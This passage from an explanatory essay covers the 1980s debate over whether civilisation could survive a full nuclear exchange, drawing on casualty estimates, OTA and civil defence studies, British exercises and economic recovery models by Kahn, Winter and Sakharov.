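# Nuclear winter and the 1980s debate over whether civilisation could survive a full nuclear exchange

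## What would a full nuclear exchange have meant in the 1980s?

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other's cities, and physicists, military planners and critics of the arms race disagreed for decades about the consequences of a war between them. Some thought a badly damaged country would rebuild. Others expected the end of organised government, a long loss of industrial civilisation, worldwide famine, or human extinction. The argument changed in 1983, when five American scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the Earth's surface for months, an effect they called nuclear winter.

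In a full nuclear exchange, the United States and the Soviet Union would have fired a large share of their strategic weapons at each other. Studies in the 1980s usually put the total yield at 5,000 megatons or more. One megaton (MT) is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT, and a kiloton is a thousandth of that. The Hiroshima bomb of August 1945 released about 12 kilotons and killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people.

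### Arsenals and targets

In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article for the journal Foreign Affairs, the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that in 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union had around 18,000 strategic warheads, built to reach the adversary's homeland by missile or bomber, with a combined yield of about 10,000 megatons (MT). Tactical and theatre weapons, meant for battlefields and regional wars, brought the total to nearly 50,000 weapons and about 15,000 MT. Britain, France and China held a few hundred megatons more. The strategic totals imply an average of a little over half a megaton per warhead, which is close to the 500 kilotons Sagan gave for a typical weapon but well below the 2 MT he gave as typical in *Nuclear Winter* (1983), written for Parade magazine.

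Nobody expected every weapon to go off, because an attack would destroy some before launch and others would fail. But Sagan argued that a small nuclear war would be almost impossible to contain, since commanders would have only minutes to decide the fate of millions while losing communications. He thought any serious study had to concentrate on exchanges of 5,000 to 7,000 MT. The US National Research Council's report on nuclear winter assumed a similar war of 6,500 MT in some 25,000 explosions, or about half the world's stock.

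Planners distinguished counterforce attacks, on an enemy's weapons and bases, from countervalue attacks, on its cities and industry. In practice the two overlapped. Airfields, naval bases and command centres often stood in or beside cities, especially in Europe. Nuclear doctrine also called for strikes on "war-supporting" facilities such as factories, refineries and railways. These need a workforce and good transport, so they are, as Sagan observed, almost by definition in or near cities. The Research Council included this overlap in its scenario. *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*, a summary that Knox (1984) circulated at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, describes 1,500 MT going to military, economic and political targets that happened to lie in or near about 1,000 of the largest urban areas.

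Even an attack aimed only at nuclear forces would have killed millions. A group at Princeton University modelled two such attacks, and the World Health Organization (WHO) published the results in *Effects of Nuclear War on Health and Health Services* (1987). A Soviet strike of 1,342 megatons on 1,215 American targets, most of them missile silos, would have killed or injured between 23 and 45 million people. An American strike of 844 megatons on 1,740 Soviet targets would have killed or injured between 25 and 54 million. The ranges are wide because the group varied the wind, the lethal dose of radiation and the spread of fire. The choice of targets affected the death toll far more than the total megatonnage did. When the group modelled 100 one-megaton bombs aimed at the most populous areas of each country, deaths alone reached as many as 66 million in the United States and 77 million in the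 Soviet Union.

### The immediate effects

A nuclear explosion kills in four main ways. About a third of the energy is released as a flash of heat, which travels at the speed of light and lasts around ten seconds for a weapon in the megaton range. The heat vaporises everything close to the explosion and starts fires further out. About half of the energy goes into the blast wave that follows. According to the WHO, a one-megaton bomb that explodes 2,400 metres up reduces small houses to debris almost 5 kilometres away, and its winds can kill people in the open at 9.5 kilometres.

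The fires may then merge into a firestorm, in which rising hot air draws in strong winds from all sides. Firestorms burned Hiroshima after the atomic bomb, and Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo after conventional bombing. Older casualty estimates had counted only deaths from the blast. WHO's experts thought firestorms very likely after a modern nuclear explosion, so they raised the estimated lethal area of a one-megaton bomb from about 100 square kilometres to about 350, and the estimated deaths by a factor of three or four.

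The third effect, prompt radiation, consists of neutrons and gamma rays that the bomb gives off in the first minute. It adds little to the death toll from weapons above 100 kilotons, because heat and blast kill over a much wider area. Fallout reaches further than any of these. If the fireball touches the ground, it sucks up soil and debris. Radioactive material condenses on the particles, and the heavier ones fall downwind within a day. A one-megaton burst at ground level can give a lethal dose to people in the open over nearly 2,000 square kilometres. A burst high enough to keep the fireball off the ground produces almost no local fallout.

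The height of the explosion and the kind of harm it causes both depend on the target. Destroying hardened missile silos requires explosions at or near ground level, which raise dust and produce fallout. Cities are soft targets, best destroyed by explosions in the air, which set them on fire. A British commission estimated that about 10 megatons on London would kill 90 percent of its 7 million people through flash burns, blast and local fallout, not counting deaths from fire, hunger or disease.

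A nuclear explosion also sends out an electromagnetic pulse, a brief and very intense radio wave that injures almost nobody directly but can wreck electronic equipment. The pulse from a single burst 350 kilometres up would cover practically all of Europe or the United States, and could damage the electricity, telephone and water systems on which any rescue would depend.

### How many would die at once?

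The highest estimate came from a WHO expert committee led by the Swedish Nobel laureate Sune Bergström, which reported in 1983 that a full exchange could kill 1.1 billion people outright and seriously injure another 1.1 billion. Medical care would be largely unavailable to the injured. Sagan wrote that most of the dead would be in the United States, the Soviet Union, Europe, China and Japan, and that the dead and injured together would make up almost half of humanity.

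The committee reached that figure by assuming that warheads would also fall well outside NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and the toll is much lower without that assumption. Martin (1982), in *The global health effects of nuclear war*, arrived at a maximum of 400 to 500 million, about a tenth of the world's population. He accepted that the number would be much higher if the attackers bombed the largest cities everywhere, but he knew of no plans for the systematic bombing of population centres in India, Southeast Asia or China. Scientists at Livermore had the same objection to a widely used scenario from the Swedish journal Ambio, in which about 5,000 warheads were sent to some 1,100 cities. *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, a review of the laboratory's research, found neither a rationale nor evidence for an attack on every large city in the world. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear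 War Volume II*, an international scientific review of 1985, put the direct casualties at several hundred million. That seems the safer figure for a war between the superpowers and their allies.

WHO warned in 1987 that nobody could predict the number of casualties with any accuracy. *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025), a draft World Health Assembly resolution, asks for an update of WHO's 1983 and 1987 reports and a progress report in 2029. Health Policy Watch reported in *WHO Gets Mandate to Update Its Work on Health Impacts of Nuclear* that WHO had received its mandate.

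Even by the highest of these estimates, more than half of the world's people would have been alive and unhurt in the first weeks. Their fate after that would have depended partly on what the explosions put into the air and how high it rose.

### Two layers of air

Clouds and weather form in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Its air mixes constantly, and rain removes smoke, dust and fallout within days or weeks. The stratosphere begins about 11 kilometres up. Ozone warms the air there, so the temperature rises with height. Warm air above cooler air resists mixing, and the layer is too dry for rain. Fine particles that reach it can stay for months or years while winds carry them around the world.

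The yield of a bomb largely determines which layer of the atmosphere its debris enters. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* (1975), part of the cloud enters the stratosphere once the yield exceeds 30 kilotons, and practically all of it does at 2 to 5 megatons or more. Radioactive material does less harm if it stays aloft for a long time, because most of it decays before it comes down. Smaller warheads leave more of their fallout in the troposphere, and it returns within weeks, while it is still dangerous. By contrast, material that blocks sunlight or destroys ozone does more harm the longer it stays up.

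### What the Academy concluded in 1975

The first broad official inquiry into such global effects began in April 1974, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency asked the National Academy of Sciences for a study. The Academy's report, *Long-Term Worldwide Effects of Multiple Nuclear-Weapons Detonations*, appeared the following year and assumed a 10,000-megaton war.

Its most worrying finding concerned ozone, which shields life from the Sun's ultraviolet light. A nuclear fireball heats the air enough to combine nitrogen and oxygen, forming perhaps 5,000 tons of nitric oxide per megaton. Large explosions carry this gas into the stratosphere, where it breaks down ozone. According to the agency's summary, the northern hemisphere might lose 30 to 70 percent of its ozone and the southern 20 to 40 percent, and recovery would take roughly three to ten years. People in temperate countries would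 suffer disabling sunburn, and skin cancer in the northern mid-latitudes would rise by 3 to 30 percent for 40 years. The change in ozone might also cool the Earth's surface by anything from a negligible amount to a few degrees. The Academy noted that a drop of one degree Celsius would end commercial wheat growing in Canada. The Livermore scientists explained that later estimates of ozone loss were lower because both sides had moved to smaller warheads, which put less nitric oxide into the stratosphere.

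Dust seemed less serious. If half of the weapons exploded at ground level, they would throw up about 25 billion cubic metres of rock and soil, roughly twice as much as the volcano Krakatoa did in 1883. Krakatoa reddened sunsets around the world for several years but caused no climatic disaster. The Academy expected much the same from the war, though it acknowledged that the comparison was very uncertain. The agency estimated that fallout would cause between 1.5 million and 30 million cancers and cases of genetic damage worldwide over 30 years. It dismissed as far-fetched the old fear that fallout would end all life on Earth.

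Readers drew different lessons from the study. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, wrote in his covering letter that mankind would survive a nuclear war, and a New Zealand newspaper, The Press, headlined its report *Mankind would survive nuclear war* (1975). The Federation of American Scientists, an independent arms control group, replied that the conclusion proved little, since a single scientist "may suggest a mechanism by which the academy would be flatly wrong". The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, was also more cautious than Handler. Its summary of the Academy's position in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) was that irreversible damage to the environment was possible, that quite small changes could greatly reduce food production, and that nobody understood the processes well enough to give a probability.

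Seven years later, scientists identified the Federation's mechanism as smoke. The Academy and everyone else who tried to assess a nuclear war had left it out. *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*, an appendix to the Research Council's 1985 report, explains that strategists had long treated blast as the main means of destruction, because every explosion was certain to produce it, and fire as secondary. Those who did study the fires looked at the heat and the burning. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out how much sunlight the smoke might block, and the nuclear winter calculation of 1983 followed from their work.

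### Five outcomes, and what "survive" means in each

Handler's claim was about the species. A civil defence planner who said that the United States could survive a nuclear war was making a claim about a country, and a much bolder one. People on both sides of the debate often used the word without saying which they meant. They argued over five outcomes:

- Recovery. The war does terrible damage, but a government continues to function and rebuilds the economy over years or decades. What survives is the state, along with enough industry to restart the rest. Civil defence plans aimed at this.
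- Collapse of government. Many people live, and some farms and factories still stand, but no national authority can move food, enforce laws or organise repairs. The state does not survive. An industrial society still might, in some regions and under other rulers.
- A new dark age. The survivors lose their industry and then the skills to restore it, perhaps for centuries. Here the test is whether an industrial society survives anywhere. The Office of Technology Assessment mentioned ancient civilisations that had simply stopped functioning after some shattering experience, although their people lived on.
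- Worldwide famine. Hunger kills more people than the weapons did, many of them in countries that no warhead touched. To survive, in this case, means that most of the world's population lives. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had already warned in 1975 that a halt in grain exports could be disastrous for poor importing countries. Nuclear winter added the prospect of failed harvests.
- Extinction. Nobody is left, and in some versions a large share of other complex life disappears as well. Only the species is at issue. Ehrlich and colleagues (1983), in *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war*, wrote that human extinction "cannot be excluded", which is a good deal weaker than a prediction.

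## Could a government and an economy have kept working afterwards?

After a full nuclear exchange, tens of millions of people in the United States and the Soviet Union would have come out of their shelters alive. They would have needed food from distant farms, fuel to move it and some authority to decide who got it. Civil defence officials believed a government could organise this if it planned ahead. Their critics doubted that it would have the means, or that anyone would still obey it. Both sides had made these arguments before anyone calculated how smoke would affect the climate.

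The most thorough public study was *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published in May 1979 at the request of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. According to *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war* in Physics Today, the committee had earlier asked OTA to check testimony by Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, who had given surprisingly low casualty estimates for a limited nuclear war. OTA found that his department had relied on some unreasonable assumptions.

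### Four attacks and what the numbers left out

OTA examined four cases, each with a Soviet attack on the United States and an American attack on the Soviet Union. Most of its estimates of immediate deaths came from the Defense Department and other government agencies.

| Attack | Estimated immediate deaths |
|---|---|
| One city, Detroit or Leningrad | 220,000 to 2.5 million |
| Oil refineries, with ten missiles | About 5 million Americans, or about 1 million Soviet citizens |
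| Nuclear forces only | From under 1 to 11 percent of Americans, or from under 1 to 5 percent of Soviet citizens |
| Military and economic targets, with much of the arsenal | 35 to 77 percent of Americans (70 to 160 million), or 20 to 40 percent of Soviet citizens |

Most of the spread in estimates for the largest case came from different assumptions about where people were and how well they sheltered. Soviet losses were proportionally lower because more Soviet citizens lived in the countryside and the smaller American warheads produced less fallout. If the attackers deliberately aimed at people, another 20 to 30 million would die on each side.

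These calculations stopped after 30 days. OTA expected many of the injured to die later for lack of medical care, and thought that millions might starve or freeze the following winter, but it saw no way to estimate how many. Its first finding was therefore that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those that analysts tried to calculate. The range of 70 to 160 million includes none of these uncalculated effects. Some, such as fires, disease and a shortage of housing, were certain to happen, but on an unknown scale. Others, such as political disintegration or a long economic decline, might not happen at all, and nobody could give odds for them.

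To make the aftermath more concrete, OTA commissioned a short story, *Charlottesville*, from the journalist Nan Randall (1979). It is set in a small Virginia city that no warhead hits. Refugees crowd in, the hospitals cannot treat everyone with radiation sickness, and residents and newcomers quarrel over food and housing. A national government still exists, but its future is uncertain. The story later became a key source for the 1983 television film *The Day After*. OTA called it informed speculation, and it is not evidence of how people would behave. But it illustrates how an undamaged town would have to cope with the needs of damaged ones, a problem that is easy to miss in casualty figures.

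OTA described the national aftermath as a race to restore production before pre-war stocks ran out. The economy would become viable once production at least equalled consumption plus depreciation (the wearing-out of equipment). Until then, stocks would have to cover the shortfall. A country with 12 months' supplies that could produce half of what it used would have two years to close the gap. If it failed, economic activity would fall further each year and many more people would die. OTA declined to predict the result because it would depend as much on social and economic organisation as on the physical damage.

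### The case for planning

In 1978 the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, which ran American civil defence and soon became part of the new Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), commissioned a more hopeful review of much the same evidence. In *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, Greene, Stokley and Christian (1979) drew on a library of 369 research reports and on meetings with more than 40 scientists and officials. They examined six obstacles: shortages of basic necessities, epidemics, economic breakdown, the late effects of radiation, ecological damage and genetic damage. They concluded that years of research had not revealed any single factor that would rule out recovery, but that nobody could prove the country would recover.

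That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a country that could overcome each obstacle on its own might not overcome them all at once. OTA gave the example of Hiroshima, where the blast destroyed the fire stations and nobody could then control the fires.

The list of obstacles also omits human behaviour and political disorganisation, because Greene and colleagues found the evidence on them unconvincing. Yet they thought that these two, along with restarting the economy, were the major unanswered questions. Robert Lifton, a psychiatrist who had studied the survivors of Hiroshima, was pessimistic about how people would behave. Charles Fritz of the National Academy of Sciences and Peter Nordlie of Human Sciences Research, who had spent many years studying disasters in peace and war, expected survivors to adapt well. Such disagreement is a reason to treat the obstacle as unknown rather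 than leave it out.

Civil defence planners relied heavily on crisis relocation. The government would evacuate cities during a crisis, before any attack, and house their residents in places that seemed less likely to be targets. Evacuees and local people would then improvise fallout shelters. Thomas K. Jones, a senior Defense Department official under President Reagan, told the journalist Robert Scheer in an interview published by the Los Angeles Times in 1982 that people should dig a hole, cover it with a couple of doors and pile three feet of earth on top. He said everyone would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around". The remark became notorious, and Scheer used it for the title of a book.

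Jones was right that earth shields people from fallout. Roughly nine centimetres of packed soil halve the gamma radiation, so three feet reduce it about a thousandfold. Such shelter would matter most after an attack on nuclear forces alone, when fallout would cause most of the deaths. OTA agreed that it could save many lives in that case, though more than a million people would die in either country even under the best conditions.

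The evidence for shelters near targeted cities was weaker. When OTA recalculated the refinery attack with ground-level explosions and assumed that people used the best fallout shelters within about three kilometres of home, deaths fell by a third. But ground-level explosions also cause blast damage over a smaller area, so the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the shelters.

A hole in the ground also provides no food, water, sanitation or medicine. OTA pointed out that people would need all of these, along with protection from one another, until production recovered, and that the soil might be frozen if they had to dig in winter. No one could reliably predict which places would be safe. The other side might also read an order to evacuate as preparation for an attack.

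Saving more people in the first month could make the following months harder. OTA warned that if immediate deaths were near the low end of the range, tens of millions more people might die later because the economy could not support them. Evacuation could still be worthwhile, but the plan would also have to cover how to feed the survivors.

### The case that planners had understated the damage

By 1982 the argument had become public and bitter. *Debating Doomsday* (Zuckerman, 1982) describes a member of Physicians for Social Responsibility and a FEMA employee arguing at a Virginia conference centre. The physicians' group held that there was no effective civil defence against nuclear attack, while FEMA spoke of "reasonable steps".

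Arthur Katz developed the pessimists' case furthest. He had written a study of the economic and social consequences of nuclear attack for a congressional committee, and in 1982 he published a book, *Life After Nuclear War*. The same year, he and Sima Osdoby set out the argument in a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington. They wrote that strategists compared numbers of warheads and megatons but rarely asked what a war would do to a complex industrial society. They examined how an attack on military targets and an attack on cities would each affect the economy, the political system and essential services. They concluded that official thinking greatly understated the damage.

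If they were right, fewer surviving weapons might be enough to deter an enemy, since each would do more harm than the planners counted. Crisis relocation would also be much less useful. Katz and Osdoby linked it to the idea of limited nuclear war, because a country that believed it could protect its people might be more willing to fight.

OTA's findings support Katz on several points. Medicines would run short early, because they have a short shelf life and the factories that made them were all in urban areas. The dead would include a large share of the country's doctors, scientists, managers and officials. The survivors would be disproportionately rural and, OTA thought, hardier than the average American, but they would lack some of the technical skills that industry needs. Surviving machines might require materials or expertise that no longer existed.

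Reason's reviewer objected in *Islands of Survival* that some of Katz's conclusions rested on theory rather than fact, and that many of his projections assumed little or no preparation. That assumption was close to the truth about the United States, although large stocks and rehearsed plans would certainly help a country by giving it more time to restore production. Greene and colleagues, who wanted more civil defence, reported that the United States had no realistic plan for managing what survived, and they recommended withdrawing the existing national plan, which dated from 1964.

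The government's authority might have been the hardest thing to restore. Under its plans for continuity of government, national officials would move to shelters away from the likely targets if they had warning. State and local officials would try to do the same, probably with less success. This might preserve a chain of command, but *The Effects of Nuclear War* gives several reasons why people might not follow it. Workers would hesitate to leave home without some assurance that nobody would loot it, and they would want to be paid in something that could buy food. Barter is inefficient, and ration cards for workers would require a stronger government than the survivors were likely to have. The government would also have to find supplies before it could share them out, and owners would hide their stocks for fear of confiscation.

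OTA thought the country might break up into regions, which might then fight one another. It also thought martial law was possible, though in practice local commanders would probably run it. These are political judgements that calculations of blast or fallout could not confirm.

### From burning refineries to hungry cities

The refinery case shows how one failure could lead to another. *The Effects of Nuclear War* describes an attack in which ten Soviet missiles carry 80 one-megaton warheads to the 77 largest American refineries, eliminating 64 percent of the country's refining capacity. The towers that separate crude oil into fuels collapse under fairly light blast, and a one-megaton explosion can destroy a refinery almost 7 kilometres away. The evidence for this step is good, because analysts knew where the refineries were and what blast would do to them. The main simplification is that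 every warhead works and reaches its target, but the Soviet Union could have kept spare missiles to replace any that failed.

The surviving refineries and imports could not make up the loss. *The Effects of Nuclear War* estimates that a typical refinery can raise its output by only 4 percent, which would bring national production to about 38 percent of the old level. Imports would fall short because the attack would also damage many of the ports equipped to handle oil. New refineries would take years to build, and many of the people who knew how to build or run them would be dead. Most of these claims also rest on engineering and industrial data.

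Rationing would stop trucks next, because the armed forces, farms, railways, police and fire services would get the remaining fuel first. OTA assumed that trains would replace trucks between cities, which seems reasonable for a country with most of its railways intact but less convincing for the cities near the explosions.

Philadelphia, which OTA examined in detail, had two of the targeted refineries. The explosions would kill about 410,000 people within 8 kilometres and severely damage or destroy eight major hospitals. The main railway line from Washington to New York passed about 1.6 kilometres from the nearest explosion. Local tracks to the port ran within a few hundred metres of a refinery, and losing them would cut rail access to the city's huge food distribution centre and its produce terminal. Trucks would have to take over when fuel was scarcest and avoid several broken highways,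 although routes through New Jersey and the western suburbs would remain open.

Philadelphia would not necessarily go hungry, because most of the country would be undamaged, farms would still have fuel, and a competent government could bring in food by road. The city's electricity would probably be adequate for emergency use, because two of its four main power stations were far enough from the explosions and much of the demand would have disappeared. OTA expected the American economy to recover eventually from this attack, after great hardship and unemployment. *The Effects of Nuclear War* predicts that an American attack on Soviet refineries would cause serious farm shortfalls, but that the Soviet government would remain firmly in control despite losing most of its fuel.

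A full exchange would begin with the same failures but leave fewer people able to correct them. Food might not be scarce at first, because fewer people would be alive to share the remaining stocks. OTA doubted that any essential commodity except medicine would run desperately short in the early period. The difficulty would be moving the food. *The Effects of Nuclear War* describes Soviet transport winding down after a large attack as fuel runs out or the military takes it. In the United States, the surviving highways might become too dangerous for long-distance trade. A city could then go hungry while grain sat in storage elsewhere. Hungry people would have more reason to rob trucks and less reason to obey officials, which would make the next delivery harder.

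There is therefore solid evidence that the refineries would be destroyed and fuel would be short, but the claim that a hungry city would stop obeying its government, and that this would stop further deliveries, rests on judgement. OTA did not think economic models could settle the matter, because the models did not show how easily one industry could substitute for another, or at what cost. Studies of earlier disasters were also of limited use, since in most of those disasters an undamaged region could send help.

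### Britain rehearses

The British government rehearsed its own plans in September 1980 in Square Leg, the home defence part of a much larger military exercise called Crusader 80. Unofficial accounts put the imaginary attack at about 130 weapons and 200 megatons, and the dead at around 29 million, or just over half the population. When a Member of Parliament asked in November 1982 for full details, including casualties, the defence minister Peter Blaker replied that a report was already in the House of Commons library and that he had nothing to add (Hansard, 1982).

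Judging by the budget, the armed forces were mainly practising how to fight the war. Hansard (1980) records a cost to the defence budget of £4.5 million, of which £4.05 million paid for moving reinforcements to continental Europe. Another £0.2 million, or about 4 percent, covered some air squadron costs and the opening of the regional headquarters from which officials would govern after an attack. Other departments may have spent money of their own.

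Britain had a detailed scheme for governing after a nuclear attack. If central government stopped working, a commissioner in each region would take full powers over internal affairs. One official text, quoted in Subterranea Britannica's *Struggle for Survival*, called for a regional administration "more autocratic in style" than peacetime government. The commissioners would set policy, and local councils would carry it out. The commissioners had protected headquarters, and after a reorganisation in 1984 each headquarters was to have about 120 staff.

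Local councils were the weak point in Britain's plans. About half of them refused to take part in Hard Rock, a national exercise planned for 1982, according to *Civil Defence in the 1980s* by Subterranea Britannica, a society that studies underground sites. Many had declared themselves nuclear-free zones. The government postponed the exercise and never revived it. New regulations in 1983 obliged councils to join exercises and keep their plans up to date, but in 1988 only half of the required county emergency centres and 140 of the 400 required district centres were working.

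There were also far too few people to do the work. London's civil defence authority estimated that it would need 50,000 volunteers just to run its emergency feeding centres. By the late 1980s, all of England and Wales had no more than 25,000 civil defence volunteers, most with little or no training. The Civil Defence Corps had reached 330,000 members in 1954, according to PoliticsHome. Officials hoped to make up the difference with crash courses in the last days before a war, but in 1980 they had cut their estimate of the warning time from three or four weeks to seven days.

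A later regional exercise, Vireg, exposed a more basic mistake. Planners in south-east England had intended to feed survivors from school kitchens, but learned during the exercise that the gas and water would have failed very early. This is better evidence than most of what either side could offer, because it came from checking an actual plan against the services it depended on. It also supports Subterranea Britannica's general complaint that British plans listed in great detail what to do but rarely explained how to do it or who would. Defenders of civil defence could fairly answer that exercises exist to find such mistakes, and that a country can correct them. By the end of the decade, Britain had its best-prepared system in 25 years, but it still existed largely on paper, and the government dismantled it after the Cold War.

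### Cascading failures in today's economy

Economies have become more dependent on one another since then. Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security at the University of York, examined the consequences in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, an October 2026 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks. He argues that modern systems for food, water, energy, trade and finance are tightly linked and were built more for efficiency than resilience. Even a limited nuclear exchange could therefore cause soaring food prices, water and power failures, and economic shocks far from any explosion. Governments might be overwhelmed just when people needed them most. *Global Nuclear Effects*, an earlier NTI paper by Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025), adds digital networks to the systems through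 which disruption could spread.

Ritchie's reasoning is close to OTA's, but his conclusion about small wars is darker. OTA mostly followed failures inside the country under attack, and it expected both superpowers to survive the loss of their refineries. Ritchie is concerned with failures that spread to countries that took no part in the war. OTA's race for viability suggests why the change matters. An efficient economy keeps little in reserve, so it has less time to restore production before its stocks run out.

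Showing that a shock would spread through these links until governments failed is much harder than showing that the links exist. The links can also help, since a country that loses one supplier may be able to buy from another. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) calls for models that can represent both disruption that grows as it spreads and disruption that other parts of the system absorb. The committee found that social and economic effects were among the least understood consequences of a nuclear war, largely because they depend on how people respond.

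## Would recovery or a new dark age have followed?

People who survived the first years would still have had to rebuild an industrial economy, and experts disagreed about whether that would take a decade, a century or far longer. The best-known optimist was Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Kahn (1959) described a study that RAND had paid for itself. He and his colleagues concluded that an all-out thermonuclear war would be a catastrophe, in some ways an unprecedented one, but a limited one. The general belief, he wrote, was that such a war would annihilate both sides, or at least do so much damage that civilisation might not survive.

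### Kahn's table

Kahn expanded the argument in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), based on lectures he gave at Princeton University. Its opening chapter contains a table titled "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States", which pairs numbers of American dead with the time the economy would need to recover.

| Dead | Economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 year |
| 5 million | 2 years |
| 10 million | 5 years |
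| 20 million | 10 years |
| 40 million | 20 years |
| 80 million | 50 years |
| 160 million | 100 years |

Kahn wanted to show that these outcomes differ enormously and that a government can prepare for a better one. A full exchange in the 1980s would have belonged near the bottom of the table. OTA's estimate that 35 to 77 percent of Americans would die equals about 63 to 139 million people in the 1960 population. By Kahn's figures, recovery would have taken between a few decades and most of a century, so many survivors would not have lived to see it.

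The recovery times are closer to informed guesses than to the results of a calculation. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a digest of Kahn's writings, quotes his defence of such figures. Kahn thought people could communicate even intuitive notions accurately only by using numbers, and said he had taken care to hedge his own with words such as "about" and "might".

Kahn began by dividing the United States into an "A country", the 50 to 100 largest urban areas, and a "B country", the smaller towns and the countryside. An enemy could destroy the A country, but Kahn believed that the B country had enough people, skills and industry to rebuild it in about ten years. Estimates like this depend on compound growth. An economy that keeps half its output and then grows by 7 percent a year regains its old level in about ten years, and one that keeps only an eighth needs about thirty. In both cases,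 growth has to begin soon after the war and continue without a serious break.

Kahn listed seven assumptions that he acknowledged were optimistic. He assumed that the political situation after the war would be favourable, that people would survive the first months and patch up what they could, that the economy would keep its momentum, and that somebody would deal with specific bottlenecks. He also assumed that "bourgeois" virtues such as thrift and hard work would survive, that people would accept workable standards for living with radiation, and that the effects analysts had neglected would turn out to be unimportant. Smoke was one of those effects, and nobody in 1960 could test whether they mattered.

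Kahn also asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* recounts that he thought they would not, because with adequate preparation a war would still allow "normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors and their descendants". He had enormous preparations in mind, such as moving factories underground and sheltering New Yorkers in caverns. The United States never built anything of the kind, so the main condition for his answer was still unmet in the 1980s.

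### Viability and the danger of a slow restart

Kahn's table suggests that a heavier attack would only make recovery take longer. The economist Sidney Winter, also at RAND, examined the possibility that beyond a certain point an economy might not recover at all. OTA's race for viability rests on the same idea.

Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, asked when the surviving resources would be enough for a viable economy. He required a permanent solution, so a country that moved food for a year by wearing out all its trucks would not qualify.

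Winter worked out the most that a damaged economy could produce with its remaining resources and technology, rather than trying to predict what would happen after a war. Good management cannot save the country if that maximum is too low, and even if it is high enough, success depends on whether people can organise themselves to reach it. He also tentatively judged how heavy an attack would make viability unlikely without prior preparation.

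An example with invented numbers shows how sharp the boundary between recovery and collapse can be. Suppose that a country needs 100 units of goods a month to feed its people and replace what wears out. After the war it has 450 units in stock and produces 40 units in the first month. Output then rises each month until it reaches 100, by 5 units if the restart goes well and by 4 if it goes slightly worse. Suppose also that once the stocks are gone, output stops growing, and each unit of unmet need reduces the next month's output by one unit, because workers are hungry and machines go without repair.

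| Month | Faster restart: output | Faster restart: stocks left | Slower restart: output | Slower restart: stocks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 390 | 40 | 390 |
| 6 | 65 | 165 | 60 | 150 |
| 11 | 90 | 65 | 80 | 10 |
| 12 | 95 | 60 | 84 | 0 |
| 13 | 100 | 60 | 78 | 0 |
| 14 | 100 | 60 | 56 | 0 |
| 15 | 100 | 60 | 12 | 0 |

For most of a year the two economies look much alike. In month 12 the slower one runs out of stocks and falls 6 units short of its needs. The shortage grows to 22 units the following month, then 44, then 88. Without the shortages, this economy would have reached 100 units in month 16, only three months after the faster one. Another 30 units in stock, about nine days' supply, would have saved it.

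The example exaggerates the speed of the collapse, because a real population would need less as people died or learned to do without. For the same reason, a real economy would stop shrinking before it reached zero. *The Effects of Nuclear War* suggests that by the time the downward spiral stopped, the United States might have returned to "the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages". OTA thought that if the Soviet Union failed to achieve viability, as many of its people could die as a result as in the attack itself.

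A government might be able to prevent this. In the example, cutting monthly use from 100 units to 95 from the start would also save the slower economy. *Three Volume 1979 FEMA Study Economic Recovery Following Nuclear Attack*, in the Black Vault's online archive of government documents, describes a computer model that FEMA used to investigate whether the state of the economy would by itself determine viability or collapse, or whether managers could change the outcome. The modellers looked for processes that could lead to collapse and then tested policies against them. But early rationing only helps if somebody has the authority to enforce it, and OTA doubted that a post-war American government would have that authority.

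### Sakharov and the loss of centuries

The most authoritative pessimist was Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had won the 1975 Nobel Peace Prize for defending human rights and was living in internal exile in Gorky. In *The Danger of Thermonuclear War*, an open letter to the American physicist Sidney Drell, Sakharov (1983) wrote that an all-out war would destroy contemporary civilisation and "hurl man back centuries". Sagan quoted the line later that year with "throw" instead of "hurl", and his version became better known.

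Like Katz, Sakharov thought modern society's complexity made it vulnerable, and he expected essential services to fail across whole continents. Sanitation would fall to a medieval level or below, and hunger and epidemics might kill more people than the explosions. Armed gangs would fight one another and terrorise everyone else. He also knew first-hand how long fallout can keep people from their homes. Before a Soviet test in August 1953, the authorities moved tens of thousands of people out of the path of the fallout, and residents of one settlement, Kara-aul, could not return until the following spring.

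He did not think people would simply give up. War and upheaval, he wrote, had shown that mankind has "unexpected reserves". But he considered it highly unlikely that society would hold together, and even if it did, the institutions on which civilisation rests would be gone. *The Effects of Nuclear War* makes a similar point about the United States, that losing the Mayo Clinic or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would mean losing more than the people who worked there, and that some estimates of recovery overlooked this.

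Sakharov's letter gives good reasons to expect a terrible decade. It is less convincing about the centuries after that, because he does not explain what would stop the survivors' children and grandchildren from rebuilding.

### What earlier disasters can tell us

RAND's economists found some reassurance in history. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, expected a period of privation after a nuclear war but concluded that the historical record did not justify pessimism about "ultimate recovery". Ultimate recovery could still take a very long time, and how reassuring the record is depends on which disasters one compares.

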